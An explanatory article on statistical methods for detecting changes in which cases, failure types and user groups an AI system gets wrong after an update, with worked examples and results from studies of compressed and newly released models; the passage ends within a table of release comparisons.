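# Detecting shifts in the composition of failures after an AI system update

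## What a shift in the composition of failures is

The composition of failures is how an AI system's failures are distributed across cases, types of failure and the people affected. A shift in composition is a change in that distribution. An update is any change that can alter the system's behaviour: new model weights, a new prompt, new settings, a new retrieval component (the part that looks up documents for the model) or new surrounding software. Developers mostly judge updates by an overall figure, such as the share of test cases the system gets wrong, but the composition can shift whether or not that figure changes.

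Suppose 10,000 people each send one request to an assistant, and a developer runs both the old and the new version on all 10,000 requests. Each version fails on 500. The error rate is 5% before the update and 5% after it, and going by that figure alone the update made no difference. But only 300 requests fail under both versions. The update repaired 200 of the old failures and introduced 200 new ones, and a breakdown of the failures looks like this:

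| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| All failures | 500 | 500 |
| Wrongful refusals | 350 | 150 |
| Fabricated answers | 150 | 350 |
| Failures in the larger group (8,000 people) | 400 (5%) | 300 (3.75%) |
| Failures in the smaller group (2,000 people) | 100 (5%) | 200 (10%) |

A wrongful refusal is a refusal of a request that the assistant should have answered. A fabricated answer is invented information presented as fact.

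The composition of failures has changed here in three ways: which cases fail, how they fail, and who is affected. Most failures were refusals in the old version and are false answers in the new one. The two groups started with the same error rate, but the smaller group's rate has doubled to 10% while the larger group's has fallen. This leaves a subgroup gap (a difference in an error measure between two groups) of 6.25 percentage points.

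These changes can occur separately. If the new version had answered 200 of the previously refused requests with fabrications and changed nothing else, the counts by type would match the table exactly, yet no case would have gone from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the 200 new failures had instead matched the 200 repaired ones in type and group, neither breakdown would have changed, but 200 people would have lost an answer that used to work. As long as both versions receive the same requests, the counts by group can change only if individual cases flip between right and wrong. In live use, the make-up of the requests, called the case mix, drifts over time, so the failures can shift even without an update.

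### Counting what changed

Running both versions on the same cases gives four possible outcomes for each case:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 (new failures) | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 200 (repaired failures) | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The 300 cases that fail both times appear in each version's total, so they cancel when one total is subtracted from the other. What remains is an identity:

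change in errors = new failures − repaired failures

In the example, the difference is 200 − 200 = 0. With 500 errors in each version, it would be zero whether there were no new failures or 500. The sum distinguishes these situations. Churn, the share of cases whose outcome changed in either direction, is (200 + 200) / 10,000, or 4%, but it could have been anything from 0% to 10%.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?*, write the same identity in terms of rates. They studied models that answer questions about images, after engineers had discarded part of the image data to save computation:

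new accuracy = old accuracy − (old accuracy × share of right answers lost) + (old error rate × share of wrong answers repaired)

With the example's numbers this is 95% − (95% × 2.1%) + (5% × 40%) = 95%. The update broke about 2.1% of the right answers and repaired 40% of the wrong ones, and these changes cancel because there were nineteen times as many right answers as wrong ones. Li and colleagues also give a reason not to let repairs offset losses too readily. In one of their models, many of the questions that the cut-down version newly got right, whichever image data it kept, could be answered correctly from the text alone, so those repairs are closer to lucky guesses than to improvements. The overlap between the two sets of questions rose from about 45% to 76% as they removed more of the image.

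Researchers call a new failure a negative flip and a repaired failure a positive flip, but they define the negative flip rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the new failures by all cases, which gives 200 / 10,000 = 2.0% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the cases the old version got right, which gives 200 / 9,500 = 2.1%. The two rates are close here because the old version was right 95% of the time. On a hard test where it was right only 25% of the time, a rate of 2% under the first definition would be 8% under the second, so a published rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

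What goes wrong can also change substantially even when the rate is low under either definition. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes a second measure, the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made. In the example, this share is 300 / 500, or 60%. The new version preserves 97.9% of the old version's right answers, but 40% of its errors are new.

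### Why updates move errors around

Retraining can change which cases a model gets wrong because training adjusts the weights to lower the average error, and many settings of the weights reach about the same average. Unless developers add something to tie the new model to the old one, nothing determines which cases the new model will get wrong. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier whose training differed only in the random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. Srivastava and colleagues found the same effect in logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in common use, when they retrained it on identical credit-risk data with a new random seed. On average, the second model got wrong 5.5% of the cases the first had got right, and about 22% of its errors were new.

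Compression is more puzzling. Engineers often store a model's weights at lower numerical precision, a technique called quantization, to make the model cheaper to run. The resulting noise can easily spoil right answers, but it is harder to see why it should correct a similar number of wrong ones, particularly on a multiple-choice test with one right option and three wrong ones. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the margin, the gap in probability between the model's top option and its runner-up. On MMLU, a four-option exam benchmark, one large Llama 2 model had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Answers with smaller margins are easier to change, and one 4-bit compression scheme changed 5.0% of that model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. When a wrong answer changes, it becomes right about a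 third of the time or somewhat more, so compression corrects roughly as many answers as it spoils.

Small random disturbances would thus leave the total flat anyway, so a flat total after compression is weak evidence that the model still behaves as it did. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found that some 8-bit conversions of image classifiers kept accuracy while flipping 2.4 to 4.1% of decisions. Two conversions by the same recipe disagreed about as often when they differed only in the sample images used for calibration. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) summarises work by Hooker and colleagues, who found that compressed networks diverge from the originals on a narrow subset of examples even when overall accuracy matches.

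A new prompt changes the input to every case but not the model's weights. According to *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), Salinas and colleagues found across 11 classification tasks that extra whitespace or a polite phrase could change a model's predictions. These tests show that a prompt can change which cases a model gets wrong, but not that the number of errors stays the same, because overall accuracy changed too. The number could stay the same if an instruction to be more forthcoming turned some refusals into correct answers and an equal number of correct admissions of ignorance into made-up answers.

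### Equal totals, unequal harm

An error count gives every failure the same weight. Suppose one fabricated answer does as much harm as five wrongful refusals. The old version's failures then do 350 + (5 × 150) = 1,100 units of harm, and the new version's do 150 + (5 × 350) = 1,900. Harm has risen by 73% with no change in the number of errors. If a fabrication is *k* times as harmful as a refusal, the update changes total harm by 200 × (*k* − 1), which is zero only when the two are equally bad. Where refusal is worse, such as when someone asks what to do about an overdose and gets no answer, *k* is below 1 and the same update reduces harm. The value of *k* can't be determined from the error count, so someone has to judge how severe each kind of failure is.

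Severity also depends on what other people have built around the system. Srivastava and colleagues imagine a finance department that uses text-recognition software to read receipts and checks the company names against a list of known fakes, such as "G00gle llc." with zeros in place of the letter o. An update improves the software's overall accuracy, but the new version tends to read those zeros as letters. That is a very small mistake on a test of character recognition, but here it changes the fake name to "Google llc.", which is not on the list, so the fraudulent receipt goes through.

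### Two models on SimpleQA

A real pair of models shows a shift in type running in the opposite direction to the worked example. SimpleQA is a set of about four thousand short factual questions, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a grading scheme that separates correct answers, incorrect answers and questions not attempted. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives these results for the older o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini:

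| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 24% | 22% |
| Errors | 75% | 26% |
| Abstentions (no specific answer) | 1% | 52% |

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), also from OpenAI, has nearly the same figures for o4-mini: 23.4% correct and 75.0% wrong.

If anything other than a correct answer counts as a failure, o4-mini fails on 76% of the questions and the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini fails on 78%. But almost all of o4-mini's failures are false answers, whereas two thirds of GPT-5-thinking-mini's are abstentions. OpenAI holds that errors are worse than abstentions, and on that view the newer model does far less damage despite its slightly lower accuracy.

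The figures cover only the type of failure, so they don't show which questions each model got right. New failures could make up anywhere from 2% of the questions, if the newer model kept nearly all of o4-mini's correct answers, to 24%, if the two models had no correct answers in common. Only results for each question could narrow that range. The table also has no information about who would be harmed.

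The same kind of shift has appeared between successive releases of one model. Artificial Analysis, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), reported that Google's update from Gemini 3 Pro Preview left accuracy on the firm's knowledge test at about 53%, while the "hallucination rate" fell from 88% to 50%. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper on the test, defines this rate as wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right. In OpenAI's model card, the same term means wrong answers as a share of all questions. By OpenAI's definition, Gemini's rate fell from roughly 41% to roughly 24%.

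### Where the methods come from

Four fields supply most of the methods for noticing such shifts. Research on model-update compatibility, which Srivastava and colleagues credit to Bansal and colleagues, examines whether a new model preserves the correct behaviour that users and other software have come to depend on. Software regression testing reruns a set of tests after each change to find what used to work and no longer does ("regression" here means deterioration after an update, not the statistical technique). *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) applies this idea to commercial language models, where repeating a test can give a different result even without an update. In drug safety, analysts search reports of suspected side effects for signals, which are patterns that suggest a possible new harm and call for investigation. They often look for disproportionality, which means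 that a type of event makes up a larger share of the reports on one product than of the reports on others. Post-market surveillance is the planned collection and analysis of safety data on a product after its release, so that the manufacturer doesn't have to rely on whatever complaints arrive.

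## Statistical tests for a change in composition

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that some quantity is the same before and after the update. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 5%. The number of failures, their types, the cases they fall on and the people they affect each need a separate null hypothesis and test. In the example of 10,000 requests, with 500 failures under each version, these tests give very different results.

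### The net change

For two versions run on the same cases, the usual choice is a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the cases that flipped:

McNemar's statistic = (new failures − repaired failures)² / (new failures + repaired failures)

If the update has no net effect, a flip is equally likely in either direction, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. In the example, the statistic is (200 − 200)² / 400 = 0, the lowest possible value. The test checks only for a difference between the two failure totals, so it can't detect a change in composition that leaves them equal.

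McNemar's test is a good test for a change in the total number of failures. Suppose there had been 220 new failures and 180 repaired ones, so that failures rose from 500 to 540. The statistic is then 40² / 400 = 4.0, which is just significant. Comparing the two error rates as if they came from separate samples of 10,000 people gives a statistic of only 1.6. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, calculate that for a model with 50% accuracy and 10% churn, ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

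Kübler and colleagues' own results show the test's limits for studying composition. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on about 25,000 benchmark questions, then repeated the run with 8-bit arithmetic in different parts of the model. Two of the 8-bit configurations had nearly the same churn, 8.7% and 9.0%. The first showed no significant loss of accuracy (p = 0.60), while the second lost 0.8 percentage points (p = 0.00002). They conclude that engineers should judge degradation by the direction of the flips rather than by their number, the measure Dutta and colleagues had proposed. That is right for degradation, but the first configuration still changed the outcome on about 2,200 questions, and the p-value does not show which questions those were or how the new failures differed from the old.

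### Types of failure

Testing for a change in failure types requires a more detailed record of each case, showing whether each version answered correctly, refused or fabricated. The rows of the table below show the old version's outcomes, and the columns show the new version's.

| | New: correct | New: refusal | New: fabrication | Old total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: correct | 9,300 | 40 | 160 | 9,500 |
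| Old: refusal | 140 | 100 | 110 | 350 |
| Old: fabrication | 60 | 10 | 80 | 150 |
| New total | 9,500 | 150 | 350 | 10,000 |

The Stuart–Maxwell test, which extends McNemar's test to tables of this kind, has the null hypothesis that each old total equals the matching new total, apart from chance. Sun and Yang (2008), in *Generalized McNemar's Test for Homogeneity of the Marginal Distributions*, give a short formula for three outcomes. Number the outcomes 1 (correct), 2 (refusal) and 3 (fabrication). Let *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ be the old total minus the new total for each, and let *m*₁₂ be the average of the two cells that record moves between outcomes 1 and 2, with *m*₁₃ and *m*₂₃ defined likewise. Then:

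statistic = (*m*₂₃*d*₁² + *m*₁₃*d*₂² + *m*₁₂*d*₃²) / 2(*m*₁₂*m*₂₃ + *m*₁₂*m*₁₃ + *m*₁₃*m*₂₃)

The differences here are 0, 200 and −200. The averages are *m*₁₂ = (40 + 140) / 2 = 90, *m*₁₃ = (160 + 60) / 2 = 110 and *m*₂₃ = (110 + 10) / 2 = 60. So the statistic is:

(60 × 0² + 110 × 200² + 90 × 200²) / 2(5,400 + 9,900 + 6,600) = 8,000,000 / 43,800 ≈ 183

The test has two degrees of freedom, because any two of the differences determine the third, so the 5% threshold is 5.99. The same 10,000 cases that gave a McNemar statistic of zero give very strong evidence of a change in failure type on this test.

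A significant result means only that at least one of the totals changed, as *A New Statistical Approach for Comparing Algorithms for Lexicon Based Sentiment Analysis* (2019) points out. To find out which, an analyst can run McNemar's test on one type at a time, treating every other outcome as "not this type". *Neurosurgical literature classification*, a comparison of automatic methods for sorting medical papers, combines the two tests in this way. In the example, 270 cases became fabrications and 70 stopped being fabrications, so McNemar's statistic is 200² / 340 ≈ 118. The size of the change also matters, and here the fabrication rate rose by 2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 2.4).

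Totals can also stay the same while cases move between types. The manual entry for *symmetry*, a command in the statistics package Stata, covers both the Stuart–Maxwell test and Bowker's test. Bowker's test compares the number of cases that move from one outcome to another with the number that move the opposite way. For each pair of outcomes, the analyst squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum, then adds the results across all pairs. Stata's example is a survey of 344 people before and after the Iran-Contra affair became public. The largest contribution came from the 56 people who went from agreeing with President Reagan's handling of foreign affairs to disagreeing, against 28 who went the other way. In the assistant's case, the largest contribution comes from the 110 refusals that became fabrications, against 10 fabrications that became refusals. McNemar's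 test on right and wrong answers leaves out all 120 of these cases because they fail under both versions.

The three tests give different results on three possible updates:

| Update | McNemar | Stuart–Maxwell | Bowker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 0 | 183 | 184 |
| 100 correct answers become refusals, 100 refusals become fabrications, 100 fabrications become correct | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 200 correct answers become failures, and 200 failures of the same types become correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |

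### Which cases fail

In the last row, 400 people received a different outcome, but every statistic is zero. Churn does reflect the change, at 4%, but it is rarely zero even without an update. Language models often choose their words partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, an answer can change because of rounding errors that depend on the hardware or on which requests the computer processes together. Kübler and colleagues saw 1.3% of outcomes flip when they reran a model, and they argue that there is no principled null hypothesis about flips.

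A developer can still measure a baseline by running the old version twice on the same cases. If those two runs differ on 3.6% of cases, an observed churn of 4% is only weak evidence that the update changed which cases fail. The developer should expect around 360 of the 400 flips even without an update. The remaining 40 are only about 1.5 standard errors, since the standard error of the difference is about 27 cases if the two comparisons are treated as independent. If the baseline were 0.5%, the same 4% would be strong evidence of a change.

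The composition of failures can change even when churn between the old and new versions matches churn between two runs of the old version. Flips between those two runs fall mostly on borderline cases, which the old version gets right only some of the time. An update could make those cases more stable while breaking others that the old version had always got right, and leave churn unchanged. Knowing how reliably the old version handled each case helps detect such a change.

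In the Llama study, Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times, with some randomness, on 12,032 exam questions. Nearly half of the questions gave the same result every time, and they recommend dropping these because running them costs money and adds little information about net degradation. But when they tested the 8-bit configuration that had lost accuracy, 202 of its 1,864 flips were on the dropped questions. Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain those 202 flips, so a study of composition should keep the stable questions.

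### Unpaired failures and the trap in shares

These methods need both versions' results on the same cases, which are often unavailable. Logs from the weeks before and after a release contain different requests, and many companies publish only totals. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes unpaired tests for such data. For types of failure, the fallback is the ordinary chi-squared test. If the example's failures came from two separate samples, the test would compare 350 refusals and 150 fabrications with 150 refusals and 350 fabrications, giving a statistic of 160, above the threshold of 3.84.

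That calculation would be wrong for the paired data, because the 300 requests that fail twice would appear in both samples. *Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for heart surgeons, warns that the chi-squared test does not account for pairing. With live requests, a significant result could also come from a change in the case mix.

Another problem with a test on failures alone is that it compares shares rather than frequencies. Suppose an update cuts refusals from 350 to 150 and leaves fabrications at 150. Fabrications rise from 30% of failures to 50%, and the chi-squared statistic is 32, which is highly significant. The new version fabricates as often as the old one did, but a chart of failure types would seem to show a growing fabrication problem. If refusals and fabrications had both doubled instead, fabrications would still be 30% of failures, and the chart would not show the increase.

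Statisticians study this problem under the name compositional data analysis. Greenacre, Grunsky and colleagues (2022), in *Aitchison's Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On*, trace the field to a paper that John Aitchison read to the Royal Statistical Society in 1982. Dividing counts by their total, a step called closure, discards the total. *An optimal normalization method for high sparse compositional microbiome data* illustrates this with counts of 1, 4 and 5, which closure makes indistinguishable from counts of 2, 8 and 10.

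Microbiologists face this problem because a DNA sequencing machine reads only a limited number of fragments per run. Gloor, Macklaim and colleagues (2017), in *Microbiome Datasets Are Compositional*, compare the machine to a habitat with a fixed number of slots for animals, where ladybugs can arrive only by displacing tigers or other ladybugs. In a real habitat, the ladybugs could move in without affecting the tigers. *Expanding the UniFrac Toolbox* describes a study that measured bacteria directly and found one species at about the same level in women with and without an infection, while another group of bacteria increased. Sequencing data would tend to show the first species declining.

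Aitchison's remedy was to analyse ratios between the parts, usually on a logarithmic scale. One advantage is that ratios don't depend on which other categories someone chose to count. In the example, the old version's fabrications and refusals have a ratio of 150 to 350. If the developer started counting 500 formatting errors as failures too, the fabrication share would halve from 30% to 15%, but the ratio would stay the same. Changing the categories can even reverse the sign of a correlation between shares. In a survey of soil chemistry, Greenacre and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between two rare elements when they used shares of all 52 elements, and −0.34 when they used shares of the nine rare earths alone.

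A ratio can't show a developer whether an update reduced one type of failure or increased another. If a system produced 350 refusals and 150 fabrications before the update, either cutting refusals to 150 or raising fabrications to 350 would make the ratio 1 to 1, but only the cut would be an improvement. The logarithm of the ratio is also undefined when either type has no failures. *40 years after Aitchison's article "The statistical analysis of compositional data"* (Coenders, Egozcue and colleagues, 2023) still lists some kinds of zeros among the unsolved problems in compositional data analysis.

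Developers usually know how many cases they ran, whereas sequencing data lacks the equivalent total. They should therefore divide the count of each type of failure by all cases, not by all failures. When only refusals fall, this gives a refusal rate that drops from 3.5% to 1.5% and a fabrication rate that stays at 1.5%. Dividing by all failures would make fabrications seem to rise. The Stuart–Maxwell test also avoids this error because it includes correct answers as a category.

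### Rare failures

A test of 10,000 cases is large enough to study failures that occur 5% of the time, but it may well miss a dangerous answer that occurs once in 10,000 requests. If a test finds no failures in *n* cases, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Finding no failures in 10,000 cases is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 10,000. For the smaller group of 2,000 people, the limit is about 15 in 10,000.

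*Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and drug safety researchers use it routinely. When planning *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, researchers calculated that if none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a result to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for the harm. This also matters when testing AI systems. If the grader misses half of the dangerous answers, the upper limit on their rate after 10,000 cases with none detected doubles from 3 to 6 in 10,000.

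Comparing two rare rates takes far more data. Suppose an update doubles the rate of a dangerous answer from 1 to 2 in 10,000. On 10,000 cases the old version would produce one such answer on average and the new version two, and there is a 14% chance that the new version would produce none. A power formula in Kübler and colleagues, adapted to a two-sided test with an 80% chance of detecting the change, gives:

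cases needed ≈ 7.85 × churn / (change in failure rate)²

Churn here is the share of cases where one version shows this particular kind of failure and the other doesn't. If the new version still fails on every case where the old one did, churn is 1 in 10,000 and the comparison needs about 78,000 cases. If the two versions fail on entirely different cases, churn is 3 in 10,000 and the comparison needs about 235,000 cases, as many as each sample would need if the versions were tested on separate samples. Far fewer cases are needed if the requests are chosen to provoke the failure. If the old version fails on 1% of them and the new version on 2%, somewhere between 800 and 2,400 requests are enough. But the results no longer give the failure rate that ordinary users would experience.

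With so few flips, the threshold of 3.84 becomes unreliable, and *evalci* switches to an exact calculation that treats the flips as coin tosses when there are fewer than 25. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 cases, in which a new method fixed eight and broke one. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven 3.9% of the time. With only five flips, the p-value is 6.25% even if all five go the same way, so the exact test cannot reach significance at the 5% level. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* favours a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 3.1% for the same five flips.

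### Many types and many groups

The simplest way to test who is affected is to run McNemar's test within each group. Suppose the larger group in the example had 50 new failures and 150 repaired ones, and the smaller group had 150 new failures and 50 repaired ones. The statistic is 100² / 200 = 50 in each group, which is strong evidence that performance improved in the larger group and worsened in the smaller one. If the groups are pooled, the two changes cancel and the statistic is zero.

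Testing many groups separately makes false positives likely. Ten types of failure in ten groups make 100 tests, and if the update changed nothing, about five of them will still be significant at the 0.05 level. Bonferroni's correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, in this case lowering it to 0.0005. *Signs of Struggle* (2025), which compares three methods for spotting distorted thinking in text, reports p-values of 0.005, 0.064 and 0.34 from three McNemar tests. Only the first is below the corrected threshold of 0.017. Holm's correction, which *IRTIQA* (2026) applies to comparisons of AI agents across languages, is slightly less strict. With three tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.017, the next with 0.025 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold.

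To detect a shift in one slice among many, Kübler and colleagues propose a test that takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of degradation and simulates how strong the strongest evidence would be if each flip were equally likely to be a gain or a loss. They applied it to six benchmarks. A Llama configuration with 8-bit weights had lost 0.1 percentage points overall (p = 0.21), but this test gave a p-value of 0.014, which suggests that the total masked a loss on one benchmark. However, this evidence is weaker than the p-value implies because the configuration was one of ten for the model, and the Bonferroni threshold for ten tests is 0.005.

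Bonferroni's and Holm's corrections limit the chance of even one false alarm, so they miss many real shifts when there are a lot of tests. Analysts usually address this by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995. For *m* tests, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% × 1/*m*, the second with 5% × 2/*m* and so on. The analyst then flags everything up to the last p-value that is within its limit. Suppose 20 slices give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.009, with the rest above 0.05. The limits for the first four are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.010, so the procedure flags all four. Bonferroni's and Holm's corrections flag only the first.

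This suits a developer who is screening for problems and can investigate each one, since a false alarm leads to some extra checking while a missed shift reaches users. But no correction can make up for slices that are too small. If the 10,000 requests are divided into 100 equal slices, each slice has 100 requests. At 4% churn, that gives four flips per slice, which is too few for the exact test ever to be significant.

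Corrections for multiple comparisons work only if the analyst counts every comparison. An analyst who reads the failures, notices that many involve medication doses and then tests that slice has in effect tested every other pattern they might have noticed. It is safest to treat the pattern as a hypothesis and test it on new cases. Checking the same figures every day after release raises the false-alarm rate in a similar way.

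## Comparing old and new versions on the same cases

The way to get paired results with the least computation is to run each version once on a fixed set of test cases and count the flips. A developer who already measures accuracy needs no further model runs, only a record of the result on each case. Much of the early work used image classifiers, and researchers have since applied this method to compressed language models, new model releases, replaced retrievers and rewritten prompts.

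### Image classifiers

Yan and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Replacing AlexNet, an early neural network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still produced new failures on about 3% of the images. In smaller upgrades, there were often about as many new failures as the net gain in correct answers. Moving from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 cut the error rate from 30.2% to 25.9%. The upgrade fixed failures on 9.3% of the images and introduced new ones on 4.9%, a net gain of 4.4 percentage points.

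Those new failures seem less alarming given that retraining without an upgrade also produces them. When Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 twice, the two copies had almost the same error rate, but the second failed on 6.4% of images where the first had succeeded. Retraining the old design therefore caused more new failures than upgrading to the better one. Starting both copies from the same pretrained weights did not solve the problem, and on a second set of photographs it still left new failures on 7.8% of images.

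A model with many errors has more room for new ones, so Yan and colleagues also compare the rate with what two models with unrelated errors would produce:

relative rate = (new failures / all cases) / (old accuracy × new error rate)

If the two copies of ResNet-18 made unrelated errors, the expected rate would be 69.8% × 30.3% = 21.1%. The observed rate of 6.4% is 30% of that, so the copies share most of their errors. In the example of 10,000 requests, the relative rate is 2.0% / (95% × 5%) = 42%.

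Training can reduce new failures. Yan and colleagues cut the rate of new failures from 6.4% to 2.4% by penalising the new model for departing from the old one, most heavily on cases the old one got right. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, cut the rate from 9.2% to about 6% for a classifier that had to learn extra categories.

### Two compatibility scores

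Srivastava and colleagues studied the same problem for people and software that have adapted to the old model, using two scores. Backward trust compatibility, which comes from Bansal and colleagues, is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version preserves (9,300 of 9,500, or 97.9%, in the worked example). Backward error compatibility is the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made (300 of 500, or 60%). The error score directly measures the composition of the new version's failures. In the example, someone who knew the old assistant well could have anticipated 60% of those failures.

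The difference matters most for accurate models. Suppose the old version is right on 97% of cases and the new one fails on 0.6%, all of them cases the old one got right. Trust compatibility is 1 − 0.6/97, or 99.4%, while error compatibility is zero. Srivastava and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they retrained a handwritten-digit classifier on ten times as much data, in which they had mislabelled some 0s as 6s and some 6s as 0s. With 30% of those labels wrong, accuracy still improved overall and on both digits, but trust compatibility fell slightly and error compatibility fell noticeably.

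Error compatibility can miss shifts too, because it leaves out repairs. If an update to the assistant repaired 200 refusals and broke nothing, 150 refusals and 150 fabrications would remain. The score would be 300 / 300 = 100%, even though refusals would have fallen from 70% of failures to 50%. A low score also doesn't show what the new failures have in common, so someone has to look at them to find out.

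Srivastava and colleagues tried this with a model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added training data in which many comedy reviews were mislabeled, as might happen if a comedy website changed its layout and broke a data-collection script. At some levels of label noise, the update improved accuracy on both positive and negative reviews but reduced it on comedies. A developer tracking accuracy by class would have seen only gains. At one of these levels, 59.5% of the new failures were comedy reviews, compared with 20% when the labels were clean. The test set had only 400 reviews, so the percentages are rough, but the increase is large enough to notice.

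The researchers also simulated the receipt-checking system described earlier by training a character recogniser on a larger data set in which a quarter of the labels for easily confused characters were wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%, and on the lower-case letter l from 77% to 17%. Accuracy on the capital Z also fell, from 79% to 21%, although its labels had not been altered. These three of the 62 characters accounted for nearly half of the new failures. The researchers estimated that the chance of misreading at least one character in the fake name "Nlke" rose from 55% to 86%.

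The new failures vary from one retraining to the next even when the data stay the same. In the credit-risk experiment, Srivastava and colleagues trained many pairs of models and pooled the cases that broke in any pair. The pool grew quickly over the first five pairs and levelled off at about 800 cases, or 40% of the test set. The models had low confidence on most of these cases, but not all. A single comparison therefore finds the cases that broke in that update, but the next retraining may break different ones.

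### Compressed language models

Dutta and colleagues brought the method to language models by comparing 16-bit models with compressed copies. Across six compression schemes and seven tasks, accuracy changed by about two percentage points at most, and usually by less than one. Flips in either direction affected up to 13.6% of answers. These are some of their results on the exam benchmark MMLU:

| Model and compression | Change in accuracy (points) | Answers that flipped |
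|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, GPTQ 8-bit | −0.01 | 0.3% |
| Yi 6B, bitsandbytes 8-bit | 0.00 | 3.6% |
| Llama 2 13B, GPTQ 4-bit | −0.14 | 6.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, SmoothQuant 8-bit | −2.36 | 13.6% |

The first three look equally safe by accuracy. An even starker case comes from GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Cohere's Command R+ model scored 69.5% before and after 8-bit compression, but 12.4% of its answers flipped, which works out to 82 new failures and 82 repairs.

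The flip count leaves out wrong answers that become different wrong answers. Dutta and colleagues reason that users may care less about these changes, and that wrong free-form answers seldom match word for word. Leaving them out matters more when studying the composition of failures. Counting them raises the flip rate for a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B on MMLU from 5.7% to 8.1%.

To see whether flips mattered outside multiple-choice tests, the researchers ran the models on 80 two-part conversations and had GPT-4 grade the replies out of ten. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 at 16 bits and 7.02 in the same 4-bit version. The researchers also read the replies and found the 4-bit model more prone to ignore instructions. When asked to start every sentence with an A, it capitalised the second word of each sentence, and a list meant to contain only books published after 1980 included some from 1954. Multiple-choice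 tests can't detect such failures. But the researchers call their reading of the replies subjective, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama scored higher after the same compression (6.81 against 6.52) despite flipping 8.1% of its MMLU answers. They attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's grading. Flips are good evidence that a model's behaviour has changed, but much weaker evidence that users will find it worse.

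No answer key is needed just to measure how much behaviour changed. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) ran original and altered models on the same text and compared the probabilities they gave to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, best predicted how often the most probable token changed. If the original gives one token 60% and another 40%, and the compressed copy gives both 50%, the total variation is 0.1. Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, the share of positions where the top token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. An average of 0.04 therefore means the top token changed at about 4% of positions.

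Compression reports more often give Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the gap between two probability distributions. Almeida Felicio compared pairs of compressors reported on different models and texts, where one changed at least 10% more choices than the other. KL divergence ranked the pair in the wrong order 11% of the time, and total variation did so 1% of the time. Neither measure shows whether the changes did any harm, since a changed token may leave an answer's meaning intact or make the rest of the answer wrong.

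### New releases of a model

Compression is meant to preserve a model's behaviour, whereas a new release is meant to improve it. Sheng and Lu studied releases from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on six benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Each version answered every question once, always choosing the most probable token and without an extended reasoning phase. They focus on five updates between comparable models. New failures turned up on every benchmark for every one of these updates, at very different rates:

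| Update and benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Old right answers | Lost in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 951 | 277 (29.1%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3, MATH | +1.8 | 449 | 248 (55.2%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, GSM8K | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, GSM8K | +35.6 | 657 | 32 (4.9%) |

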